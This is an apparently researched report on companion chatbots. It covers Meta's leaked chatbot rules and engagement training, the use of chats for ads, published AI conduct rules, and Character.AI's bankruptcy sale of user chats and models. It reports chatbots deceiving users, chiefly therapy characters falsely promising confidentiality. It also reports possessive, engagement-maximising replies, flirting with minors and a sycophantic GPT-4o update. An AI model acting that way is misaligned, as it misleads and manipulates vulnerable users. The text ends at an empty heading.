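Meta's rules allowed a chatbot to write something false if it acknowledged that the content was untrue. One example the rules permitted was an article alleging that a living British royal had a sexually transmitted infection. A disclaimer informs the person who asked for the article but does little to protect the person it is about, because anyone can copy the text without the disclaimer. Reuters also found that the rules allowed false medical information, although they prohibited definitive medical advice in phrases such as "I recommend".

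Meta removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, which he said banned content that sexualised children. He admitted that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently. Meta left other passages that Reuters had questioned unchanged and declined to share the revised document.

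Stone's explanation is only partly convincing. People who approve 200 pages may not read every example, so they can miss a bad one. But someone wrote these examples, and the separate limit for children under 13 suggests that the writers had considered how the rules should vary with age.

Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School, who studies how technology companies regulate speech, distinguished between a platform that lets a user post troubling material and one that produces it. She considered the legal position unsettled but the moral difference clear. Meta, which has long written rules about what its users may post, used the Content Risk Standards to decide what its own products could tell them.

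### From a rule to a reply

Rules influence a chatbot's replies through the people and models that train and filter it. The chatbot does not normally consult a document of this length before it answers. Meta has not published its procedure in detail. On 8 September 2025, days before the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, US Senator Edward Markey wrote to Meta to ask how it had approved the standards, how staff added examples to them, and how it used them in developing and testing its chatbots (Senator Markey's office, 2025).

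Providers commonly begin by turning such rules into a labelling guide. Contractors compare a user's message and a possible reply with the guide's examples, then mark the reply acceptable or unacceptable. The provider can then fine-tune the chatbot on the acceptable replies and use the same labels to train a safety filter. If the guide wrongly accepts a type of reply, the chatbot may learn to produce it, and the filter, which looks like an independent safeguard, may learn to let it through.

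Deleting a passage from the guide does not undo this, so the provider also has to find the affected labels, correct them and retrain the models, or block the replies some other way in the meantime. A rule about minors also works only if the system identifies the user as a minor. The Italian inspectors who tested Replika showed how easily a child can get around an age check.

Meta stated in the standards that they did not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" replies. This is a reasonable way to write a list of limits, but a chatbot still has to choose among the replies that the limits allow. Suppose Mina writes, "Everyone at work hates me. You're the only one who gets me." The candidate replies are invented:

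- "I get you like nobody else ever will."
- "That sounds lonely. Is there anyone at work you trust a little?"
- "Maybe they hate you for a reason."

A reviewer working from a list of limits might reject only the insult. If the provider then selects for engagement, its rule for choosing between the other two is:

reply sent = argmax *E*(*r*), for *r* in *T*

Here *T* is the set of tolerable replies and *E*(*r*) is the engagement that a reward model predicts for reply *r*. The possessive reply could easily score highest. A provider that aimed to serve Mina would keep the same limits but replace *E*(*r*) with an estimate of how much each reply would help her, which is much harder to measure than engagement.

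Meta trained its characters for engagement, as Nie and colleagues described. Nobody outside Meta knows exactly how the company combined this training with the Content Risk Standards. But tightening the standards' limits would remove only the worst replies, and the training would still reward engagement among the rest.

### Contractors and parents

The people who label replies also read users' messages. Four contract workers, hired through the platforms Alignerr and Outlier to review Meta AI conversations, told Business Insider that users often disclosed their real names, telephone numbers and email addresses, as Smith (2025) reported in Fortune. They said that unredacted personal data was more common in Meta's projects than in similar work for other Silicon Valley companies. Four accounts are too few to show how common it was across all of Meta's projects, but by all four accounts, the company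 had not removed such details from everything the workers read.

Meta replied that it deliberately limits the personal information contractors see and gives them procedures for handling it. According to Fortune China (2025), the company added that contractors working to personalise its AI may see certain personal information, as its privacy policy and AI terms allow. This is hard to avoid, because a reviewer can't judge whether a reply suits a user without knowing something about that user.

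Reviewers see both users' data and the rules for judging it, so they could alert the public to problems with either, but their jobs are insecure. In February 2026, workers at Sama, a contractor with headquarters in Kenya, reported having to view private and sometimes explicit footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. According to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026), Meta ended the contract about two months later, which Sama said affected 1,108 workers. The timing could discourage other reviewers from speaking up, though it does not prove that Meta ended the contract because of the complaints.

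Meta has also given parents a partial view of their children's chats. In July 2026 it introduced alerts for parents when a child discusses suicide or self-harm with its AI (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta AI adds additional safety measures*). In October it added controls to the Meta AI app that let parents see the topics a child has asked about, but not the conversations (Hutchinson, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*). Showing only topics protects a teenager's privacy better than showing transcripts, although a single word can reveal a pregnancy or a sexual orientation. The topics also don't show parents how the chatbot replied, and the problem with the rules that Reuters exposed was the replies they allowed.

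### What Meta does with conversations

In October 2025, Meta (2025) announced that it would use people's text and voice conversations with its AI to personalise the posts and advertisements they see. It began notifying users on 7 October, and the policy took effect on 16 December. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking might see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and ads for boots.

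Meta said it would not use conversations about topics such as religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs and trade union membership to show people ads. The table shows how that promise would apply to four invented messages.

| What Mina tells Meta AI | Excluded topic? | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| "Which trails suit a beginner?" | No | Ads for hiking boots |
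| "My antidepressants make me sleepy." | Yes, health | No ads based on this topic |
| "We've split up and I need a cheap flat." | No | Ads for flats, furniture or dating apps |
| "I can't face work tomorrow. You're the only one I can talk to." | Unclear | It depends on whether Meta's software treats the message as being about health |

Meta's list of excluded topics closely resembles the special categories in European data protection law, but it omits people's sex lives, which users are far more likely to discuss with a companion chatbot than their trade union membership. The words "such as" may mean that Meta also excludes topics it does not name. Neither list includes loneliness, debt or grief, although users may consider them equally private and advertisers may find them useful.

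The promise also covers only advertising, not recommended posts or training. According to Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, Facebook's revised privacy policy covers users' prompts, the replies they receive and the feedback they give, and lets Meta use these interactions to improve its products. The policy also covers what other people tell Meta's AI about a user. If Mina's sister asks it for advice about Mina, Meta can collect information about Mina even though she took no part in the conversation. Scatter Lab's collection of both sides of KakaoTalk conversations raised the same problem.

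Users who talk to the AI cannot opt out of this use of their conversations. They can limit ads on particular topics or block individual advertisers, but *Your Meta AI Chats Will Soon Influence the Ads You See* (2025) notes that neither setting keeps the conversations out of Meta's targeting. It adds that Meta would not use chats from before 16 December. If a user has not added their WhatsApp account to Meta's Accounts Center, which links accounts across its services, Meta will not use their AI chats on WhatsApp to personalise its other services.

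Meta introduced the policy in "most regions" and said it hoped to extend it everywhere. Press reports at the time named the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea as the exceptions. Each has a data protection law that would have required Meta to justify the new use of conversations, and the Korean regulator had already rejected vague consent in the Lee Luda case.

Christy Harris, Meta's privacy and data policy manager, told reporters that people already assumed the company used their chats this way, and that it wanted to notify them before it started (Fortune, 2025). Some users probably did assume this, but expecting a practice is different from agreeing to it. If most users had no objection, Meta would have lost little by letting the others opt out.

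In June 2026, Meta announced that it would also use people's activity on other companies' websites and apps to personalise its AI's replies, starting the following month in the US and several other countries. Gangwar (2026) explains in *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites* that users can switch off this personalisation, but Meta will still collect the data. A chatbot could therefore respond to what Mina has been shopping for, and what she tells it could determine which ads she sees next.

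Using conversations for advertising gives Meta a financial interest in what people disclose as well as in how long they talk. The answer to a friendly question such as "What are you doing this weekend?" can be useful for selling restaurant ads. Meta has not said that it trains its chatbots to draw out such information, and there is no public evidence that it does.

### Published rules about companionship

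Willison (2025), a software developer who comments on language models, called Meta's leaked chatbot rules grim, but said that documents like them are among the best evidence of how a system is likely to behave. He wanted AI companies to be more open about such rules. Some already publish theirs, and two of the best-known sets deal directly with emotional reliance.

OpenAI (2025) ranks the rules in its Model Spec by authority. A "root" rule overrides instructions from both users and the developers who build products on OpenAI's models. In October 2025 the company added a root rule called "Respect real-world ties", which bars the model from taking part in a relationship that undermines a person's capacity or desire for meaningful relationships with other people. In one example, a user is developing romantic feelings for the chatbot. The approved reply is warm and treats the feelings as acceptable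 if they do not lead the user to withdraw from the rest of life. The rejected reply claims a special connection and tells the user that others could never see them as the chatbot does. By that standard, "I get you like nobody else ever will" would be a violation, even though a list of merely tolerable replies might allow it.

The rules for teenagers are stricter. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026), OpenAI says that ChatGPT should not use romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings or consciousness.

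Anthropic published the current version of its constitution for Claude in January 2026. The constitution allows reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection. Claude may give emotional support, but should also show that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude only because the conversations do them good, as they would return to a trusted friend. Businesses that build products on Claude may not instruct it to manipulate users against their own interests, for instance by exploiting their emotions.

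Anthropic and OpenAI could disagree about a housebound person who, after careful thought, prefers a chatbot's company to that of their neighbours. Anthropic's test gives considerable weight to the person's own judgement, while under OpenAI's rule it would matter whether the relationship had weakened their wish for human company, whatever the person thought of it. Anthropic's approach respects the user's choice, but a chatbot can pass the test more easily if it has helped to shape that choice.

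Microsoft released a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public comment on 14 September 2026. The code applies to the company's own MAI models (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). The 37-page draft is meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Its main rules require models to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than get around a restriction (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). These rules address systems that resist their operators. A chatbot could obey all of them and still make a lonely person dependent on it if its operators had trained it to do so.

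### What publication makes checkable

Published rules let people tell whether a bad reply is a fault or something the company intended. When the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers, outsiders could not know that Meta's internal standards permitted it, because Reuters had not yet obtained them. OpenAI had already published rules against sycophancy when it released the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. The rules did not prevent the update, but users could point out that it broke them. Publication also lets readers compare versions and see when a company weakens a promise.

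Outsiders can also test a model against the rules, using OpenAI's own set of tests, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) released in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI reports that newer models comply better, though it attributes a small part of the improvement to judging older models by more recent rules. The company acknowledges that its models do not yet follow the rules fully. Training may lag behind a new rule, teach something unintended or fail to cover unusual situations.

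Emotional reliance is especially hard to test in this way. A short exchange can reveal a possessive reply, but the rule on real-world ties concerns a person's relationships with other people, which may change over months and which no transcript fully records. OpenAI has added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for its new models (*Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*), but passing those tests may not predict a model's effect on someone who talks to it every night for a year.

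The Model Spec also describes only the model. OpenAI notes that product features such as memory and monitoring also affect users' experience, and that the document omits some internal policies and most details of training. An outsider could confirm that ChatGPT gives the approved answer about romantic feelings without learning who reads the conversation or how long OpenAI keeps it. Researchers comparing providers' privacy terms have to find that information elsewhere.

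OpenAI has also committed to optimising replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This goes further than anything in Meta's standards because it concerns the purpose of training as well as its limits. But OpenAI decides which time is beneficial, and testing individual replies cannot show what it rewarded in training. An independent auditor would need access to the reward signals and the experiments OpenAI used to choose between versions of the model.

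## Character.AI: selling a platform and its users' chats in bankruptcy

OpenAI and Anthropic can keep to their published rules for as long as they own their chatbots, but Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, is about to lose control of its chatbots. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and offered almost everything it owned for sale, including its AI models and millions of people's conversations with its characters. The buyer will hold those conversations and decide how the characters behave.

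### From the filing to the auction

Character.AI filed under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, which lets a business keep operating under court supervision while it deals with its debts. At least seven families had sued the company, alleging that its chatbot had contributed to suicides or damaged users' mental health. These lawsuits hastened its financial decline, according to *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). In the best-known case, Megan Garcia alleged that a character had drawn her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts before his death. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that the parties settled and the case ended in October 2026.

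Bankrupt companies often sell their assets through an auction with a "stalking horse", a first bidder whose offer sets the minimum price. According to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Disney became the stalking horse for a licence to some of Character.AI's technology on 13 October. The Delaware court approved the bidding rules on 4 November, which allowed Character.AI to name another stalking horse for everything else. On 14 November, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had been formed the day before.

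The auction took place on 1 December. The next day, the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had won the bidding for the platform and Disney had won the bidding for the licence. Another bidder, Immersive Holdings LLC, can buy the platform if the sale to Smirks and Pangs fails. Press reports mention three different prices, which are easy to confuse.

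| Price | Bidder | What the money would buy |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million in cash, plus some of the company's liabilities | Smirks and Pangs, opening bid | The platform, with its models and user data |
| Over $32 million, partly in cash | Smirks and Pangs, winning bid | The platform, without the accounts of under-18s |
| $20 million | Disney | A non-exclusive, perpetual licence to some intellectual property, and certain legal claims that belonged to the company |

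The winning bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The remaining $7 million or more is "other valuable consideration", which the company did not itemise in its announcement. Disney's $20 million purchase is separate, and the company has told the court that Disney is not buying personally identifiable information.

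Both sales need the court's approval to become final. The court first scheduled a hearing for 3 and 4 December, then moved it to 7 and 8 December. As of 6 December, the hearing had not yet taken place, and the company hoped to complete both sales around the end of the month.

### What the buyer would receive

Smirks and Pangs would take over the brand, website, apps, AI models and user accounts. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale in November. *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (Illinois Attorney General's Office, 2026) summarises their account of the data, which includes chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Character.AI links each chat to the user's profile and to metadata such as an IP address, and it gave risk scores to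 users it had flagged.

The account figures come from company records that Kentucky's attorney general quoted in an earlier lawsuit, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Rijo's *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (2026) notes that the 2.1 million are accounts whose holders declared that they were under 18. Children who falsely said they were 18 or older are therefore not counted.

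Character.AI has about 12 million monthly users worldwide, who spend an average of two hours a day on it. Even if all of them were American, roughly nine million US accounts would go unused in a typical month. Many of the people who hold those accounts have probably forgotten what they wrote, and some may not learn of the sale.

The risk scores, though last on the list, deserve particular attention because they would let a buyer find people in crisis by sorting a table instead of searching the chats. A responsible owner could use the scores to direct people to help, which is presumably why the company created them. But Williams and colleagues found that a chatbot trained on users' ratings learned to single out vulnerable people from notes about them, and a risk score is easier to use for that purpose than any note in their experiment.

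### The therapist who promised confidentiality

Many users had reason to believe that their conversations were private, because the characters told them so. Ellen Hengesbach of the U.S. PIRG Education Fund and Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America, two consumer groups, tested five therapy characters on the platform for *No license required* (2026). *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026) reports that all five, the most-used therapist and psychiatrist characters the researchers tested, told the researcher that the conversation was confidential. One replied, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me. That's a promise."

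In June 2025, the Consumer Federation of America (2025) and other groups had already asked for an investigation of Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio over "therapy bots" that falsely claimed licences, experience and confidentiality. The January 2026 test again found a false promise of confidentiality.

No employee needed to write that promise. Language models are trained on human text in which therapists reassure their clients about confidentiality, so a character told to act as a therapist is likely to do the same. The promise was false because the character had no control over the log. The company stored the conversation and, according to the training disclosure Jones cites, used people's interactions to train its models.

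Character.AI could argue that its characters are fictional and that only its written policy describes what it does with data. That argument is fair when a pirate character promises a user half the treasure. It is much weaker when the therapist character promises privacy, because a user who asks whether a chat is private is asking about the real chat, not the story. A user deciding whether to mention an eating disorder also sees the character's promise on the screen, but may not have seen the privacy policy since signing up. A human therapist would normally have a professional duty to keep such a promise.

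Five popular characters are a small sample and may not be typical of the platform, but they were the most likely to receive this kind of disclosure. A separate filing by the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, quotes the chatbot assuring a user that it would share nothing "unless you give the okay".

### What bankruptcy law does with personal data

US bankruptcy law has dealt specifically with personal data since 2005. Congress acted after Toysmart, an online toy shop, promised customers that it would never share their details and then tried to sell them when it failed. Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code, which governs sales outside the ordinary course of business, now has a rule that works in three steps:

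1. The court looks at the privacy policy in force on the day the company filed for bankruptcy. If that policy did not prohibit the transfer of personally identifiable information to unaffiliated buyers, the rule imposes no restriction.
2. If the policy did prohibit it, the company may still make a sale that is consistent with the policy.
3. For a sale that breaks the policy, the court must have a consumer privacy ombudsman appointed and hold a hearing. It can then approve the sale if it has considered the circumstances and nobody has shown that the sale would violate other laws.

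The rule thus protects customers only to the extent that a company made them a promise. A company can avoid it by promising less, and nearly every online privacy policy now reserves the right to transfer data if the business is sold. Character.AI's August 2025 policy contained such a clause. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) quotes it as allowing the company to "disclose certain information" in a merger, acquisition or sale of assets.

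The attorneys general quote a different sentence from the company's policy: "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". The company could argue that the two sentences are consistent because transferring data along with a business differs from selling a list of customers. California's privacy law makes a similar distinction. But people who read the sentence probably would not have guessed that an investor could buy their chats at auction.

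Character.AI changed its policy on 1 July 2026 while it was "actively seeking to sell its assets", according to the US Trustee's filing, as reported by Smalley. Because the statute applies to the policy in effect on the day of the bankruptcy filing, a company could in theory remove an inconvenient promise shortly before it files. The US Trustee called Character.AI's policy "ambiguous" and wanted the company to produce earlier versions and explain how it had told users about the changes. Nobody has shown that the July update weakened the policy, but the court could not rule that out without the earlier versions.

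The Code's definition of personally identifiable information suits a shop like Toysmart better than a companion chatbot. It covers names, home and email addresses, telephone numbers, and other information about an identified person if disclosing it would lead to someone contacting or identifying them. The rule therefore covers a conversation about suicidal thoughts only if it can be traced to someone, however intimate it is. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Smalley that detailed chats over several months can identify people even after names are removed. A company might still claim that removing names avoids the rule.

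### How the court came to order an ombudsman

A consumer privacy ombudsman is an independent person who advises the court on how a sale would help or harm customers' privacy, and how to reduce the harm. The US Trustee asked for one on 27 October, particularly to examine data about minors, health and anything else users would reasonably expect to be private. Two days later, 39 states and the District of Columbia adopted the request in full. They added that the company's motion did not make it "readily apparent" that it wanted to sell the whole platform as well as Disney's licence (Rijo, 2026, *39 states and DC say Character.ai user data needs a privacy ombudsman*).

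The company replied that its policy allowed the transfer and that the law therefore did not require an ombudsman. It also warned that it was short of cash and could not afford a much longer process. But it said it was negotiating with the US Trustee and would consent to an appointment in appropriate circumstances. At a hearing on 30 October, Judge Brendan Shannon encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one.

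By 18 November the judge had ordered an appointment. *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026), a release from the Oregon Department of Justice, announced the order and said the US Trustee had chosen a data privacy expert, named in the court record as Lucy L. Thomson. The attorneys general credit their own pressure for the decision, but the circumstances had also changed. In October the only named bidder was Disney, which wanted no user data, and by mid-November the company had found a buyer for the chats.

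Thomson's review covers more than the data defined as personally identifiable information. According to the Oregon release, she is to review any sale that includes users' accounts, conversations or sensitive details, as well as the company's AI assets and the running of the platform. She could therefore ask which conversations were used to train a model, as well as who will hold the chat logs. She must report to the court before any sale, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), but her role is advisory, and the judge can approve a sale she opposes.

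Thomson also had little time, with less than three weeks between her appointment and the hearing in December. The similar bankruptcy of 23andMe, a company that analysed customers' DNA, moved more slowly. 23andMe filed in March 2025 and first proposed hiring its own "customer data representative" with a narrower task. After states objected, the judge approved an independent ombudsman at the end of April (Claims Journal's *23andMe Will Have Court-Appointed Overseer for Genetic Data in Bankruptcy* (2025)). The US Trustee chose Neil Richards, a law professor (WashU Law's *Neil Richards to Act as the Consumer Privacy Ombudsman*). His report was due on 10 June, about six weeks after the judge's order and a week before the sale hearing (White and Williams' *Data for Sale*).

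The two cases also differ in what the buyer agreed to do. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, said 23andMe could transfer customers' data but the buyer must honour the original privacy terms (Privacy Daily's *23andMe Seeks Appointment of Data Representative in Bankruptcy Sale* (2025)). The eventual buyer, a non-profit led by a 23andMe co-founder, agreed to do so. In the Character.AI case, the contract for the opening bid contained no such commitment.

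Some lawyers doubt that ombudsmen achieve much. *Privacy Theater in the Bankruptcy Courts* (2023), a law review article, describes how a bankrupt firm's managers have to sell it for as much as they can while claimants compete for the proceeds. Customers' privacy brings in no money, and protecting it can lower the price. An ombudsman at least gives the judge a report from someone who doesn't gain from a higher bid, but the judge decides whether the report changes the terms of this sale.

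### The contract of 16 November

In October, the attorneys general set nine conditions for anyone who acquired the platform and its data, including that they honour users' opt-outs. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the standard contract the company filed on 5 November included none of them. The 60-page contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November contains more about users. Rijo (2026) examines it in detail in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*.

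The buyer made the deal conditional on a court order approving the transfer of chats and account data "without requiring any further consent of any third parties", including users. The chatbot had told people that it would share nothing without their permission, but under this clause nobody would ask them for it.

The commercial reason is that most owners of dormant accounts would never answer an email, so the buyer would lose their data. Saubestre argued that customers should at least have to opt in. Character.AI could easily ask active users when they next log in. Accounts whose owners never return could stay out of the sale, since the transfer does not benefit people who don't use the service.

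In the same contract, the company made statements about privacy consents, age checks, minors and its dealings with state attorneys general. These statements expire when the sale closes. Users could not have enforced them anyway, because the company made them to the buyer. Buyers in such cases often accept that the statements will lapse, because a bankrupt seller could do little to compensate them if one later turned out to be false. Until closing, a buyer who discovers that a statement is untrue may be able to withdraw.

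The more serious gap is that Smirks and Pangs did not commit to any privacy or safety rules for the period after closing. Under the contract, the court order must not impose obligations the buyer has not agreed to. The judge can still attach conditions, but the buyer might then walk away. The backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, makes that threat weaker than it was in November, provided it would accept the conditions.

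The order must also declare that the buyer has no liability for "any user interactions" before closing. Bankruptcy courts commonly allow a sale free of earlier claims, because a buyer who inherited lawsuits would pay less, leaving less for creditors. Those creditors can include people who say the chatbot harmed them, who would have to compete with the other creditors for whatever money remains in the bankrupt company.

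The division would be awkward for a relationship that continued through the sale. Suppose Mina had created her sea captain on Character.AI, and he encouraged her from October to February to cut off her sister. She could bring a claim against the bankrupt company for the conversations before the sale and against the new owner for those after it, even though the captain and the model behind him might not have changed. The new owner could reply that the damage was done before the sale.

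### The attorneys general and the company's reply

The attorneys general filed their objection on 20 November, according to Jones's docket list. They asked the judge to reject both the terms of the sale and the choice of Smirks and Pangs as first bidder, along with the $350,000 fee it would collect if someone else bought the platform. They argued that any sale should exclude children's chats and other sensitive data and include protections for users.

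Some of their complaints concern secrecy. They said the company had told bidders about its safety failures and possible legal trouble, but had not told the court, the states or users. The contract named no parent company or investors, and it allowed foreign investors whose identities only Character.AI would learn. The only employee the buyer had to hire was Character.AI's top lawyer, although the company had told the court that the two had no ties. Faisal (2026) has since reported in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* that the buyer belongs entirely to Octave Fund I, a venture fund managed by Octave Advisors in New York. That answers part of the complaint, but the fund's investors remain unknown.

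The attorneys general also objected that the buyer could pass the data to a related company or a new owner without telling anyone. They said the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or carry out users' deletion requests. Even if the contract does not require deletion, other laws might in some states. A separate federal law requires a company to get a parent's verified consent before it passes on the personal details of a child under 13.

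The company answered on 2 December, alongside the auction result. It said that "this transaction is not a sale of user data to a data buyer", because Smirks and Pangs would keep the platform running, and accounts, characters and chat histories would move with it so that users could continue without interruption. It also said that no under-18s' accounts or associated data would transfer.

The first half of this answer is stronger than the attorneys general acknowledge. Without a buyer willing to run it, the platform was likely to shut down. People who grieved for the old Replika or for GPT-4o would be unlikely to want a court to protect their privacy by deleting their companion. For an adult who talks to a character every evening, moving the chat history to the new owner helps keep the relationship going. But this justifies only the uses needed to run the service, not selling the histories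 to a data broker. A ban on resale would have little effect on an owner who intends only to run the platform.

The exclusion of minors meets one of the main objections, at least on paper, but how well it works depends on how the company identifies them. If it relies on declared ages, the chats of children who lied about their age will be transferred with those of adults. The announcement also does not say whether the exclusion covers the earlier chats of someone who wrote to a character at 15 and has since turned 18.

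The company would also still hold the data it excluded from the sale. A bankrupt business that is winding down is poorly placed to protect 2.1 million children's conversations, but deleting them immediately could destroy evidence that families need for their lawsuits. An independent custodian could hold a sealed copy, as in the Lee Luda case.

### Selling models built on disputed data

The exclusion covers children's accounts and their data, but the models will go to the buyer. Kentucky's attorney general has accused the company of "retroactively repurposing user data to fine tune" its language model, and of hiding how it collected and used children's data, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI*. If this is true, the buyer would still get some of the value of the children's chats through the models.

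Jones wants the judge to pause the sale of both data and models until he can establish how the company built the models. Deleting the minors' conversations would leave any model trained on them unchanged. The attorneys general also asked the court to exclude certain sensitive data and the models trained on it. Winters wrote to Judge Shannon that there was precedent for "algorithmic disgorgement", making a company give up a model it built with improperly obtained data.

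The precedents differ from this case. In 2022, WW International, the weight-loss company formerly called Weight Watchers, had to destroy models built with data that its Kurbo app had collected from children under 13. Everalbum, which ran a photo app, had to destroy models developed from users' biometric information. Both orders came from Federal Trade Commission cases over the companies' use of data. Judge Shannon, however, is deciding on a sale. He would have to withhold a major asset from creditors because of allegations by Kentucky that no court has tested.

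Allowing the sale also has drawbacks. Once the buyer has trained new versions on top of the old model and the company no longer has to run it, the disputed data becomes harder to separate out. If Disney's licence includes trained models, a later order to destroy them would have to cover a second company. An order that frees the buyer from earlier claims could also cause a dispute over whether a regulator that proves its case in 2028 can still demand the model's destruction.

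The judge has options between ignoring the question and destroying everything. According to the states' filings, Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had records showing, in material respects, where each model's training data came from and which consents and policies applied. Jones rightly wants someone to review these records, which could show whether the company trained a particular model on children's chats. If it did, it might still have a version from before that training, which the buyer could build on instead. Incomplete records would count against the company's assurances.

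The court could also approve a conditional sale, in which the buyer takes the models but must preserve the records, and must retrain or delete a model if a court later finds the data unlawful. This would keep the characters available in the meantime. It would also make the models less valuable, and the contract gives the buyer grounds to refuse a condition it has not agreed to.

### Who decides how the characters behave

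After the sale closed, Smirks and Pangs would control every layer that Character Technologies had controlled, from the language model to the safety filters. The instructions users wrote for their characters would stay in effect only as long as the new owner honoured them. The owner might also switch to a cheaper model, which could change familiar characters as abruptly as GPT-4o's retirement did.

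Character.AI's limits on minors are equally easy to change. The company voluntarily restricted minors' access to some chatbot features, and Alaska's acting attorney general, Cori Mills, has warned that a future buyer could reverse this (Alaska Native News' *Acting Attorney General Cori Mills Helps Secure Privacy Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026)). The new owner will not receive under-18s' existing accounts, but the published terms do not stop it from accepting new ones, subject to state and federal law.

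The company says in its announcement that the buyer is "committed to maintaining the high safety and privacy standards" of the platform, but Rijo's account of the November contract doesn't include this commitment among the buyer's obligations. The terms may have changed during the auction, and a final order could still make the commitment binding. Otherwise, users would depend on the intentions of an owner with no record of running a chatbot.

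The new owner's intentions are hard to predict from the price. An investor who pays $24.7 million in cash needs revenue from subscriptions, advertising or other sources, and users already spend two hours a day on the platform. The new owner could use the chat histories to train a reward model for engagement, as Chai did, with far more data than most start-ups could collect. It might equally decide that further lawsuits are the greatest danger to its investment and make the characters more cautious. Staff who understood the old safety filters might have helped with that, but the lawyer was the only employee the November contract required it to hire.

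The ombudsman can comment on the platform's operations, although her statutory task is to advise on privacy. She could recommend that the buyer stop characters from promising confidentiality, since that affects what people disclose. She would find it harder to recommend limits on flirting or possessive replies, which affect users' wellbeing more than their privacy. The attorneys general can pursue those limits through consumer protection law, which they argue Character.AI's service already appears to violate. If they are right, the new owner would be running an unlawful service from its first day, whatever the sale order releases it from.

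## Independent studies of companion apps: privacy policies, design and farewells

Unlike the ombudsman in the Character.AI bankruptcy, who can ask the company for its records, outside researchers normally have to rely on a provider's published terms, its app's screens and its chatbot's replies. Several groups studied companion apps this way in 2025 and 2026. Their work is good evidence of what providers reserve the right to do and how their apps treat new users, but it reveals much less about what happens to a conversation once it reaches the server.

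### The terms of six romantic apps

*The Governance of Intimacy* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the privacy policies and terms of service of six popular platforms. Three are Western (Nomi, Replika and Ani, a character in xAI's Grok) and three are Chinese (Maoxiang, Xingye and Zhumengdao). Two of the researchers coded all the documents independently, and the group settled disagreements by discussion. The researchers read both types of document because one can undercut the other. Grok's terms, for example, give xAI a licence to share users' content for "any purpose", which conflicts with its privacy policy.

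Most of the providers keep data for as long as they consider necessary or the law requires. Replika lists retention periods for different kinds of data, and Maoxiang and Zhumengdao cite Chinese rules that require them to keep logs. Only Nomi promises to delete data immediately and irrecoverably, though outsiders cannot test that promise.

All six apps may use conversations to train or improve their systems. Grok users can opt out in the settings, Zhumengdao users have to contact the company, and Maoxiang users can do either. Zhan and colleagues found no way to opt out of Nomi, Replika or Xingye's use of conversations for training. They argue that the broad licences in the terms cancel out even the existing opt-outs. This is an overstatement, because a company that offers a training switch and ignores it could be misleading its customers, whatever its copyright licence permits. But they are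 right that opting out does not remove what a model has already learned.

Users of the Western apps keep the copyright in what they write, but this gives them little control. Replika's terms require users to grant a licence that is "perpetual, irrevocable, and sublicensable". Nomi's terms allow the company to use people's content in financing, selling or transferring the service, so a buyer could receive their chats, as may also happen with Character.AI.

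Four of the providers also disclaim responsibility for what their chatbots write. Zhumengdao tells users to verify its output independently, especially numbers, times and factual statements. This is sensible advice for factual claims, but it is little help to someone whose companion has urged her to leave her husband.

The two groups differ most on children. The Chinese providers say they use real-name checks to identify minors. Once Maoxiang identifies a user as a minor, the account cannot create characters, comment or spend money, and a minor who has verified their name cannot lift these restrictions before turning 18. Grok accepts users from age 13 but warns that its output may include sexual situations and violence. Replika and Nomi say they are for adults but describe no way of detecting children. The Chinese providers also commit to labelling AI-generated content, which national rules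 have required since 2023. None of the Western documents mentions a similar duty.

A drawback of real-name checks is that they tie a person's legal identity to an intimate record. Grok and Replika gave the clearest accounts of which data they collect and why, and the Chinese documents were not more open in general.

An app may have safeguards that its policy doesn't mention. For example, Replika's documents describe no age checks, although the Italian inspectors had already tested some.

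### How general assistants compare

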